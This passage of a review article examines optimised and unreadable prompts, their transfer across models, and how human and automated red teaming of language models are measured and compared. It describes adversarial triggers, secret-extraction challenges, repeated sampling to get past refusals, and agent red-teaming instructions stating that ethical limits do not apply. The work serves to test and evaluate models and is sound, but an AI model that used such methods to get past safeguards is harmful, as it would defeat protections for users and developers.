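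Gibberish prompts optimised for accuracy did about as well as readable ones. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA with gibberish and 54.4% with readable but unrelated prompts, compared with 41.1% for the best of seven standard prompts. Such prompts can hardly have told the model anything about physics or chemistry. However, the gibberish still contained some English about how to give the final answer, so part of the gain may come from formatting. Some of the standard prompts also gave suspiciously low scores elsewhere, with the 27-billion-parameter model solving only about half of GSM8K's school-level problems.

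### Different activity inside the model

A model's internal activity might show whether it processes optimised prompts the way it processes ordinary language. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human templates, AutoPrompt's token sequences and OptiPrompt's vectors on facts from LAMA, using two small open models from Meta with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model averaged 28.8% accuracy with human templates, 46.1% with token sequences and 58.0% with vectors.

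The models assigned AutoPrompt's token sequences extremely low probabilities. On the larger model, *perplexity*, which rises as a text becomes harder for the model to predict, was about 400 for human templates and about 30,000 for AutoPrompt's. Kervadec and colleagues also recorded which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 for two prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for two of different kinds.

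They then looked at which words most strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. The units typical of human templates responded to words such as "noticed" and "really". In the smaller model, those typical of AutoPrompt responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename", and those typical of learned vectors to strings of punctuation and code. Kervadec and colleagues tentatively conclude that only human prompts use a properly linguistic circuit. For AutoPrompt, though, the evidence comes from just four units in each model, and in the larger model those units responded to more ordinary words. The researchers also could not explain how units that respond to code help a model name the right continent.

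They found that these pathways do depend on training. When they repeated the random-weights control on the larger model, AutoPrompt scored zero in nearly all cases, and learned vectors could at best produce the most common answer.

A later experiment makes separate pathways look less likely. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, optimised unreadable prompts to have the same effect as ordinary ones on 17 open models. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds using a few of the model's internal features. In most layers, switching those features off disrupted both kinds about equally, which suggests that the optimised prompts don't depend on them more than ordinary prompts do. A model can therefore represent an unreadable prompt differently and still use much the same internal processes to respond to it.

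### What the tokens do

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed such prompts token by token in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They gave six open models the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia and recorded how each model continued them. Then they searched for a sequence of ten tokens that made the model produce exactly the same continuation. One beginning ended with a critic's name and the words "of Slant Magazine wrote", followed by an opening quotation mark. The model continued with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The ten-token version was mostly nonsense, but it contained the word "critics" and also ended with an opening quotation mark.

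To see which tokens mattered, they removed one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

| Model | Prompts that could be shortened | Average tokens removed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 0.4 |

Some of the nonsense is therefore padding, because the algorithm had to fill ten slots. The prompts for the last model, the only one trained to follow instructions, had hardly any padding. Most people use models of that kind, so it would have been useful to test more than one.

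The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace. The model has to continue directly from it, and an opening quotation mark after "critics" leaves few sensible continuations. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimised prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pairs formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation are about as common as those in normal writing.

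Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token of the Pythia-6.9B prompts with each of 10,000 common ones. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these substitutes tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Some replacements changed the continuation in an understandable way, as when replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one jumble of tokens changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Clear cases like this were the exception. Where a replacement changed a single word of the continuation, the new word was closer in meaning to the new token in only 59% of cases, compared with about half by chance.

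The prompts are not just lists of keywords either. Shuffling all the tokens except the last left almost nothing of the original continuation.

The study's four researchers could pick out the influential tokens to some extent. Tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. However, they could see the continuation while they judged. The result shows that an expert can partly explain an optimised prompt afterwards, but not that anyone could have predicted its effect.

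The same tests had similar effects on the original Wikipedia text. On average, 61% of its tokens could be removed without changing Pythia-6.9B's continuation. The last token again mattered most, and the others divided into keywords and replaceable filler. Melamed and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. Removing the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing "Tom". In the unreadable counterpart, which starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", the final full stop also mattered most.

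### Unreadable text that models can use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, asked whether an unreadable string can carry the meaning of a whole passage. Their search started with the passage's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, and then replaced tokens to make two models more likely to reconstruct the original. They gave the resulting strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, along with ordinary questions about the passage. One set of passages described invented companies and people, so that the models could not answer from memory, and the other contained simple mathematical problems.

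| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |

The comparison with shuffled text shows how well a model does with keywords alone. The search added about 26 points on both sets, so it did more than preserve the words. Still, much of the original usually remains in the string. For example, the optimised version of "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" contains "stock", "price", "Inc." and "20%". Duan and colleagues report that results were much worse when they excluded the original tokens. Their experiments are good evidence that models can read badly garbled text, but much weaker evidence of a hidden language that only models understand.

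They also trained models on 1,000 examples that kept the original answers but had unreadable strings in place of the instructions. Llama-3-70B then scored 74.8% on a mixed benchmark, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 63.1% with no instructions. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 54.7%, 55.7% and 51.6%. Most of the smaller model's score therefore did not depend on the instructions, readable or not.

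### A weakness or a curiosity

One argument that optimised prompts reveal existing behaviour is that some of their effects also appear with ordinary text. If models rely heavily on the last token and a few keywords, and ignore much of the rest, an unreadable prompt only makes this easier to see. Such models could also misread normal sentences in which those cues are misleading.

However, Melamed, Rakotonirina and Duan and their colleagues all optimised their strings to reproduce the effect of an ordinary text, so it is not very surprising that the strings contain keywords from that text or end as it does. A prompt optimised to cause an error has no original text to reproduce, and it may work in some other way.

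Sceptics can add that no customer types a string with a perplexity of 30,000. A failure on such input may be genuine without affecting any normal user. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes models that receive a short jumble of characters from several scripts. Their output often describes the jumble as unreadable and suggests asking for clarification, but then continues, sometimes repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. The jumble contains no clear request, so it can hardly have told the models to keep writing. These examples were chosen as illustrations and don't show how common the behaviour is. The behaviour would matter to a company that pays for every token or receives corrupted files, but much less to someone asking for a recipe.

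The most useful evidence about a particular prompt would be an ordinary sentence with the same effect. Wallace and colleagues' trigger "nobody", for example, made models deny that one sentence followed from another. A tester could write natural pairs in which the "nobody" sentence does follow, such as "Everyone is out on the beach" and "Nobody is indoors". If the models get these wrong too, the search has found a weakness that affects normal English.

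"Zoning tapping fiennes" is a harder case. The tester could first remove words one at a time to see which of them lower the accuracy. If "fiennes" caused most of the drop, the tester could then check whether the model also misjudges favourable reviews that mention the actor Ralph Fiennes. If no natural review had the same effect, the trigger would still matter wherever strangers can submit any text they like, but it would be little evidence of how the model treats honest reviewers. The tester could never be quite sure that no such review exists, because there might be one that nobody had thought of.

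## Whether failures carry over to other wordings, datasets and models

A search finds a prompt, an exact string of tokens, using one set of items and one model. If the prompt still causes failures after a small edit, on a new dataset or on another model, the effect is unlikely to be an accident of that combination. Researchers call this persistence *transfer*. It is harder to achieve than success in a held-out re-test, where the fresh items normally come from the same dataset.

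A failure that carries over to other models may still come from a faulty test. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, every model that answers the new question correctly will appear to fail, so this false failure may carry over better than a real weakness does. The same is true of failures caused by a scoring rule that marks a common form of answer as wrong.

### Shuffled and shortened prompts

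*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compared learned and hand-written prompts on three-way entailment, using sentence pairs from two datasets, CommitmentBank (CB) and MNLI. For each dataset, the researchers trained on four different samples of 200 labelled pairs and averaged the results. These results are now dated, because the model was RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters and came out in 2019.

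AutoPrompt's token search produced the learned prompts, each with ten trigger tokens. The hand-written template was "[second sentence]? | [blank], [first sentence]", with the label words "yes", "no" and "maybe".

To measure how much a change to the prompt or the items hurts, Ishibashi and colleagues used the *rate of degradation*:

rate of degradation = 1 − (average accuracy after the change) / (average accuracy before it)

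If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 0.25. A negative rate means accuracy rose. The table shows accuracy after the prompt's tokens were shuffled or deleted.

| Change to the prompt | AutoPrompt, CB | Hand-written, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Hand-written, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 95.1% | 37.7% | 65.5% |
| Tokens shuffled | 54.2% | 92.7% | 34.3% | 59.3% |
| Most harmful single deletion | 59.4% | 93.3% | 36.6% | 55.4% |
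| Last seven of ten, or all three, deleted | 51.3% | 94.6% | 36.5% | 52.6% |

On CB, shuffling the tokens gave a rate of degradation of 0.21 for AutoPrompt and 0.03 for the hand-written template. The learned prompts also did worse the further the new order was from the original. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that learned prompts rely strongly on token order, and the drop of 14 points supports this. However, the CB scores are consistent with a test set of only 56 pairs, in which case differences of 2 or 3 points would amount to one or two answers per run.

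The contrast with the hand-written prompt is harder to interpret. The researchers expected shuffling to make that prompt less effective by changing its meaning, but it consisted of only three punctuation marks, which have little meaning.

A larger problem is that the hand-written condition trained all of the model's parameters, while AutoPrompt changed only the trigger tokens and label words. The retrained model depended little on its prompt on CB, where it scored 94.6% with all three punctuation marks removed. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of who chose the wording with the effect of retraining the model. A fairer test would retrain the model in both conditions or in neither.

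On MNLI, AutoPrompt seems less sensitive to deleted tokens, but it had little accuracy to lose. It started at 37.7%, and guessing among three labels would give about 33.3%. Deleting one token lowered its accuracy by at most 1.1 points, while the retrained model lost 10 points when its third token, apparently the comma, was missing.

The rate of degradation doesn't show how much of a prompt's advantage over guessing is lost, because it divides the loss by total accuracy rather than by accuracy above chance. On MNLI, shuffling gave both conditions a rate of about 0.09. But AutoPrompt lost 3.4 of its 4.4 points above chance, or more than three quarters, while the hand-written condition lost 6.2 of 32.2, or about a fifth.

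*DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to mathematical problems. Qwen 2.5 3B's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems, while Llama 3 8B's fell by only 3.2 points on another. The paper attributes Llama's small loss to its low starting score of 26.4%.

### Another dataset for the same task

Ishibashi and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Trained on | Condition | Tested on CB | Tested on MNLI |
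|---|---|---|---|
| CB | AutoPrompt | 68.3% | 36.1% |
| CB | Hand-written | 95.1% | 43.4% |
| MNLI | AutoPrompt | 42.9% | 37.7% |
| MNLI | Hand-written | 43.8% | 65.5% |

The prompts AutoPrompt optimised on CB were hardly better than guessing on MNLI, although the task was the same. This suggests that the search had picked up features of CB rather than a general way to ask about entailment. The prompts optimised on MNLI did better on CB than on MNLI, so their rate of degradation should be −0.14. The paper gives 0.12, apparently because the two accuracies were swapped in the formula.

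The hand-written condition lost even more than AutoPrompt in the move from CB to MNLI, with a rate of 0.54 compared with 0.47. But the template was the same on both datasets and only the retrained parameters differed, so this result shows how badly the training transferred and gives no information about the wording.

Leidinger and colleagues provide better evidence on wording, because they left their models unchanged. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, prompts phrased as questions averaged 88.0% on film-review sentences, while prompts phrased as statements averaged 65.0%. On a second set of film reviews the order reversed: questions averaged 58.4% and statements 71.9%. Someone who tested only the first dataset would have concluded that this model works better with questions.

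OPT-30B's large gain from "may" instead of "might" also failed to carry over to another dataset or model. On the second set of reviews, OPT-30B scored 1.6 points higher with "might", and on the first set, the gap between the two words was under 1 point for LLaMA-30B. A hand-written prompt can therefore fit one dataset or model by chance, even though nobody optimised it.

### Edits that should change the answer

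Another test keeps the prompt the same and changes the items. Two people rewrote the second sentence in 100 pairs from CB and MNLI. In one pair, the first sentence mentions the Withers' eldest boy and the second says the family had only daughters, which is a contradiction. Rewriting the second sentence to say they had no sons keeps that label, while rewriting it to say they had a boy changes the label to entailment.

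| Items | AutoPrompt, CB | Hand-written, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Hand-written, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5% | 95.5% | 40.5% | 71.0% |
| Edited, same label | 55.5% | 93.0% | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| Edited, opposite label | 42.3% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 61.2% |

Edits that kept the label did little harm in either condition. When edits changed the label, accuracy on CB fell by more than 50 points in the hand-written condition, a relative drop of 0.56, compared with 0.22 for AutoPrompt. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt is the more robust of the two, but both ended at about 42% on CB. AutoPrompt lost less because its accuracy was lower to begin with, and on MNLI it stayed far behind the hand-written condition.

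The fall to 41.8% still reveals a real weakness in the retrained model, which too often keeps its answer when an edit should change it. But the model did respond to some edits, because one that never changed its answers could be right only on pairs it had originally got wrong, at most 4.5% of all pairs. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to the 200 examples used to retrain it.

A tester can also use both kinds of edit to choose a prompt. Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *Zero-shot Approach to Overcome Perturbation Sensitivity of Prompts*, took sentences such as "battery life was great" and replaced "great" with "terrible" or "excellent". A prompt earned a point if "terrible" changed the label and a point if "excellent" left it the same. The highest-scoring prompts classified reviews more accurately than the original prompt. The method needs no labelled items, so the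 prompt cannot encode the most common answer in a training set, as the "Antarctica" prompt did.

### Moving prompts between older models

Prompts found by token search are harder to transfer between models because each model splits text into tokens in its own way. The search can join fragments into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split differently. Learned vectors are even harder to transfer, because the same list of numbers has no fixed meaning across models.

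In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on 15 models to find prompts for the facts in LAMA, then gave each model the prompts found on the others. The table compares three sources of prompts for five of these models. The prompts in the middle column were found on the smaller version of BERT, which scored 50.1% with them itself.

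| Model tested | Its own AutoPrompt prompts | Prompts found on BERT | Hand-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 49.5% | 47.0% | 35.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 44.1% | 37.8% | 31.6% |
| T5-large | 42.0% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| GPT-2, medium | 18.6% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-2, small | 11.4% | 4.7% | 7.2% |

Prompts optimised on BERT performed only slightly worse on a larger version of the same model. They lost more on models with a different design, such as T5 and GPT-2, which process text differently from BERT, but they still usually beat the hand-written prompts on models that the search had never used. Across all 15 models, they averaged 26.9%, compared with 22.0% for the hand-written prompts.

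That advantage depends on which model the prompts were found on. Those found on T5-large averaged only 18.9%, below the hand-written ones. A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation would also score 26.9%. Since AutoPrompt can steer BERT towards a common answer such as "bishop", part of what transfers may be a bias towards such answers rather than a better way of asking for facts.

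Rakotonirina and colleagues tried to make prompts transfer better between models by having one model propose tokens and another choose among them. When BERT proposed and T5-large chose, the average score rose to 29.5%, and T5-large scored 44.5%, better than with its own prompts. But when T5-large proposed and GPT-2 chose, the average was 16.0%, lower than when either model was used alone. Searching with several models can therefore help, but only with a suitable pair, and the researchers had only preliminary ideas about how to choose one.

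Prompts that cause failures with one model or dataset also carry over to others only some of the time. Wallace and colleagues found the trigger word "nobody" using two models, and it was just as harmful to a third. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that triggers found on one sentiment classifier lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 to 51%, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on a different set of film reviews by 18 to 34%. For newer models with safety training, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that triggers do not transfer reliably.

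### Newer models

Most of the recent evidence concerns prompts optimised to raise accuracy. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used six methods to optimise prompts for solving chess puzzles on eight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Every search started from the same one-sentence instruction. The researchers then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to each of the other seven models.

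Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the starting instruction, 16 did worse and two did the same. The prompt that transferred best came from Jev 1.13, a system that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing an answer. That prompt helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best method applied to DeepSeek directly had averaged 16.3%.

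A prompt's large effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on others. Optimisation raised accuracy most for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, from 26.3% to an average of 33.9% with the best method, but the best prompt for that model lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models.

Without Jev's prompt, there are 24 improvements and 16 losses. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give at least 24 heads about 13% of the time, so there is little sign that the other prompts generally help. The researchers also chose each prompt by its score on the same 559 puzzles they used to test transfer. This probably exaggerates the gains on the original models more than those on other models, because the choice did not depend on the other models' answers.

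Lesort and colleagues also checked whether better puzzle-solving leads to better play. Three models each played 30 short games against Stockfish, a chess engine, with the starting instruction and again with the best prompt. By the engine's estimate, their moves gave away only slightly less with the best prompt, and the difference was not statistically significant. But Qwen3.8 27B was checkmated in 9 games instead of 14. The quality of play varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

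In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, on a hard entailment test with 400 items. When a model received a prompt optimised for another model, its accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than with its ordinary prompt. About 9.6% of its labels changed, so the drop in accuracy again understated how many answers were different.

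They then gave all 11 models the same ten alternative prompts and recorded how far each prompt moved the log-odds on every item. For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line could predict from the other's. It averaged 0.48 for the log-odds themselves but only 0.09 for the shifts the prompts caused. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, r² was 0.84 for the log-odds and about 0.10 for the shifts.

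The items a rewording affects in one model do little to predict which items it will affect in another, even when the same company made both. Variation between runs may explain some of this, since it lowers the correlation between models most when the rewording's effects are small.

Smaller tests also show that prompts optimised on one model don't always help another. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but by less, and a few did worse than the prompts they replaced. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for separating tangled conversations. One type of prompt also helped Gemma-4-12B, but another that had consistently helped Qwen mostly lowered Gemma's score.

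*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It shortened worked examples as far as it could for each of six models while keeping them effective, then tested the shortened versions on the other five. The examples shortened for Gemma-2-9B worked on all five, and those for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none. For some models, a higher temperature led to even shorter examples, which transferred less well. Optimising a prompt for a single model may remove parts that are unnecessary for that model but necessary for another.

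### An effect found in only one model

If a prompt makes one model fail but has no effect on others, the failure isn't necessarily a fluke. Models learn from different texts, and a fault can come from the texts that one of them learned from.

*Mid-Think* (2026) traces one such effect to the models' training data. Many reasoning models learned from worked solutions that begin with "Okay". Qwen3-8B solved 92.3% of a set of mathematical problems when its reasoning began with "Okay", compared with 82.2% when it began with "We". DASD-4B-Thinking had learned from solutions that begin with "We need", and starting with "We" raised its accuracy from 82.4% without reasoning to 88.8%. Each effect depends on how the training solutions happened to start. This also explains why some effects transfer, since models from different companies may have learned from similar solutions.

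Models can also fail the same test for different reasons. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. One model had trouble with arithmetic on larger numbers, though its reasoning seemed largely intact. Two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, were apparently repeating patterns from their training data, and their accuracy dropped only under the benchmark's original prompt. A prompt that restored their accuracy might not help the first model.

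Suppose that 100 prompts each appear to lower a model's accuracy, and that 50 of these results are accidents, 30 come from faults that few other models have, and 20 come from faults that many models share.

| Cause | Prompts | Also lower another model's accuracy | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Fault in few models | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Fault in many models | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Of the 21 prompts that transfer, 19 (90%) reveal a real fault, as do 31 (39%) of the 79 that don't transfer. These shares depend on the invented numbers, but transfer is strong evidence of a real fault whenever accidental failures rarely transfer. When many faults are specific to one model, a prompt's failure to transfer is only weak evidence against a real fault.

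To find out which of the other 79 are real faults, the tester has to retest them on the original model with new items and repeated runs. The tester can then make small edits to the prompt to see how narrow each confirmed fault is.

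## What direct comparisons of human and automated testing show

Once testers have confirmed that failures are real, they can compare how well people and programs find them. Most of the direct evidence comes from *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system behave in ways it should not. Red teamers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts they judge successful.

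In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In many of its challenges, the user has to get a language model to reveal a secret. The logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated attempts had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

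These figures depend on what counts as an "attempt", but not on anyone's opinion of what the model wrote, because the website verified each solution with a signed token.

### What counts as an attempt

Each of the 214,271 attempts is a single message to a model, and only 1.97% of them succeeded. The two headline rates use a different unit, the pair of one user and one challenge. A pair counts as solved if that user ever solved that challenge, however many messages it took.

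| How the user worked on the challenge | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

The 69.5% combines the last two rows, which together make up 5.2% of all pairs. The paper describes this 5.2% as a share of users in one place and as a share of attacks in another.

Sending more messages gives a tester more chances to solve a challenge. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8 messages in a manual session and 472.5 in an automated one. The automated figure cannot be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 messages, nearly twice the total in the logs. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged about 72 messages at most.

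If every message had a 2% chance of success, whoever or whatever wrote it, the chance of at least one success would be 15% with 8 messages and 77% with 72. This is only a rough guide because users could return for further sessions, but sending more messages could by itself produce a gap as large as the one in the logs.

How the sessions were labelled adds to the problem, because the logs do not record who used a program and the researchers had to infer it. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most on the number of messages, and had two language models examine the likely cases of automation. As a result, a person who gave up after three messages counts as a manual failure, and a program that succeeded on its fifth message probably counts as a manual success.

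Programs still have the advantage of persistence. In one session, a program failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have kept trying that long. But the study does not show that a program's messages are better than a person's.

### Who chose to automate

Users chose whether to automate. Those who can write a program to do so are probably more skilled and determined than the average user of the site, where 41% of users never solved anything. These differences between users may therefore explain some of the gap.

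Mulla and colleagues point to another kind of selection: users have more reason to automate a hard challenge than an easy one. Weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by its approximate number of automated pairs gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate. The choice of challenges therefore explains little of the gap, but this weighting cannot correct for differences in skill or persistence.

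Selection also affects the finding that manual work was 5.2 times faster when it succeeded. Anyone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so the quick solutions are nearly all manual. The 5.2 figure also doesn't match the paper's medians of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation, which differ by a factor of nearly eight.

The researchers recommend that people devise strategies and programs carry them out. Users who mixed the two methods did worse than those who only automated, but this does not refute the advice. Many of the mixed group may have turned to a program after failing by hand, which would make mixing look less effective than it is.

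All seven researchers work at Dreadnode, the company that developed Crucible, so they have a commercial interest in how people see automated testing, but they discuss the main selection problems openly. The models are also old, and many of the challenges use GPT-3.5, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI reported that people in multi-turn conversations got past models' defences more often than automated tests limited to a single turn. The comparison changed the number of turns as well as the tester. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues warned that human and automated attacks are hard to compare because they differ in skill and in cost per attempt.

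An invented example shows how much cost matters. Suppose an hour of a skilled person's time costs as much as 1,000 automated attempts. In that hour, the person makes 20 attempts at a goal, each with a 5% chance of success, while each automated attempt has a 0.1% chance. The person has a 64% chance of reaching the goal (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the program has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For the same money, the two are about equally likely to succeed, even though each of the person's attempts is 50 times as likely to work.

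### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and they must measure those quantities validly. In the paper's medical analogy, a new treatment isn't shown to be better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

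To say what a success rate estimates, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals the test represents, and what the attacker may do. The number of tries belongs in that specification. If a method succeeds 2% of the time on each try, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 0.64

Two identical methods could appear to have success rates of 64% and 2% if a tester reported the best-of-50 rate for one and the single-try rate for the other.

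The formula converts one rate into the other correctly only if every goal is equally hard. The methods in this table all succeed on an average of 2% of tries.

| How success varies between goals | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 64% |
| One goal in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% |
| One goal in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% |

A fair comparison therefore needs the result of every try on every goal, which published studies often leave out.

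Chouldechova and colleagues found a published study that reported success rates of 89% for a new automated method and 31% for an older one. The new method was allowed 392 responses for each goal, and a scoring program picked the most promising one, while the older method was allowed only one response. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but it isn't possible to tell from those two success rates.

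They also measured how well plain repetition works. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one response as a success. An earlier study of the same model had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries each, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Even so, designers of an automated method should show that it beats plain repetition before crediting its success to the design.

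### How a faulty judge adds successes

Even if two rates estimate the same quantity, errors in judging can distort them. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The measured rates still differ because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The values of h and f below follow from the numbers in this example.

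| System | h | f | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 46% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% |

A judge that wrongly passes some failures favours whoever makes more tries per goal, which is usually the program. Suppose the judge passes 2% of failed tries and these errors are independent. A program that never succeeds but makes 50 tries per goal will appear to reach 64% of its goals, the same share it would reach if it really succeeded on 2% of its tries. A person who also never succeeds but makes only five tries per goal will appear to reach 10%.

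Changing how success is judged can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that scored the same attack method in two ways. By a fixed rule, it succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. With a model as judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Judges' error rates may also differ between human and automated attacks. Some judges mistake meaningless or made-up output for a harmful answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable prompts produce more of this output. A judge that experts have checked only on responses to human-written prompts could therefore overstate how often automated methods succeed. Testers should measure a judge's error rates separately for each method and each target.

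### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate gives every goal the same weight, however little harm it involves. One of the 160 requests in that test on Llama 2 asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests on political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A method that got answers to all ten would score 100% on this category, though only one of those answers would clearly break the policy.

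The success rate also does not show how many different faults produced the successes. Suppose a program reaches 60 of 100 goals through a single fault, while a person reaches 20 through 12 different faults. The program has three times the success rate, but one repair would stop all 60 of its successes, and the developers would learn more from the person's results. Ribeiro and colleagues' small experiment with CheckList avoided this problem by counting serious bugs instead of failed items.

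A success rate also excludes any harm that nobody listed as a goal. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, including engineers and product managers. They found that companies lacked user-centred testing methods and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. More attempts at the existing goals, by people or programs, would not have revealed those risks.

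The label "human testing" also gives little indication of the testers' skill. More than half of the interview participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and the most experienced had four years. Such a group might have a very different success rate from a few specialists.

The attack success rate does not matter for some purposes. A developer looking for unknown faults can learn a lot from one surprising conversation, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude this use of red teaming from their criticism.

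### Instructions for people and for programs

Human and automated testers also tend to receive different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Instructions for people usually open with an objective and often list things testers must not do. Instructions for AI agents usually assign a role and a goal, and often state that ethical limits do not apply. If the agents succeed more often, this may be partly because they had fewer rules to follow.

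To measure how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers. A language model adapted each set to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then used each version to attack five target models, and another model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
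|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with definitions of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied those odds by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

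The effect of examples is harder to interpret. Whether a version contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets it came from, so other features of those sets could be responsible. Collecting thousands of responses doesn't solve this problem, because there are still only five sets. No people took part in the experiment, so it cannot show whether human testers would react to the instructions in the same way.

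A difference of several points between a human and an automated test could easily come from the instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers publish their instructions, or at least describe their main features if the full text would be dangerous.

### Combining people and programs

Many researchers hope to combine human judgement with a program's ability to make many attempts. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a project from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, tested one way to do this. Its program rewrites test prompts from the point of view of a *persona*, an invented person with a particular background. The program can create personas itself or use ones that people have written.

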